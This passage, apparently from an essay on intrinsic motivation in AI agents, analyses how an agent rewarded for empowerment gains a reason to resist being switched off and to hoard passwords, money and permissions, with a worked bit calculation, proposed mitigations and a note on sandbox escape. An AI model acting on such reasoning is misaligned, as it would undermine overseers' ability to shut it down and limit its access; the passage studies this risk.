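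A drive for control carries a different risk, because an agent rewarded only for empowerment has a reason to resist being switched off. An agent that can bring about eight different outcomes has 3 bits of empowerment, and one that is switched off has none. If the first agent has a 10% chance of being switched off before the next step, its expected empowerment at that step is 2.7 bits. Disabling the switch would raise this to 3 bits. The agent also has a reason to hold on to passwords, money and permissions it doesn't need, since unused options still add to its empowerment.

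One reply is that the first part of this argument applies to almost any objective, because an agent that has been switched off can't find novelty or information either. The second part is more specific to empowerment, but how much it matters depends on how far ahead the agent looks. The empowerment-seeker on the grid with lava was timid and took control of nothing. The one with the alarm is more worrying, because it gave up a permanent answer to keep a display it could control. Designers could limit the danger by counting only outcomes inside a game, or by rewarding the agent for increasing a person's options instead of its own. In the second case, the agent would still need to know which options people care about.

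These arguments are about simple agents and formulas, and it is uncertain how far they apply to a deployed system with many other influences on its behaviour. ARC Prize saw no evidence that Astra tried to break out of its sandbox while writing code for the games, but Astra was solving assigned puzzles, so this doesn't test a drive for control.

Using weights fitted to human play doesn't make such a drive safe either. People who favour empowering elements in Little Alchemy 2 also get bored, care what others think and need sleep. The regression leaves these out, so an agent built from it would lack them too.
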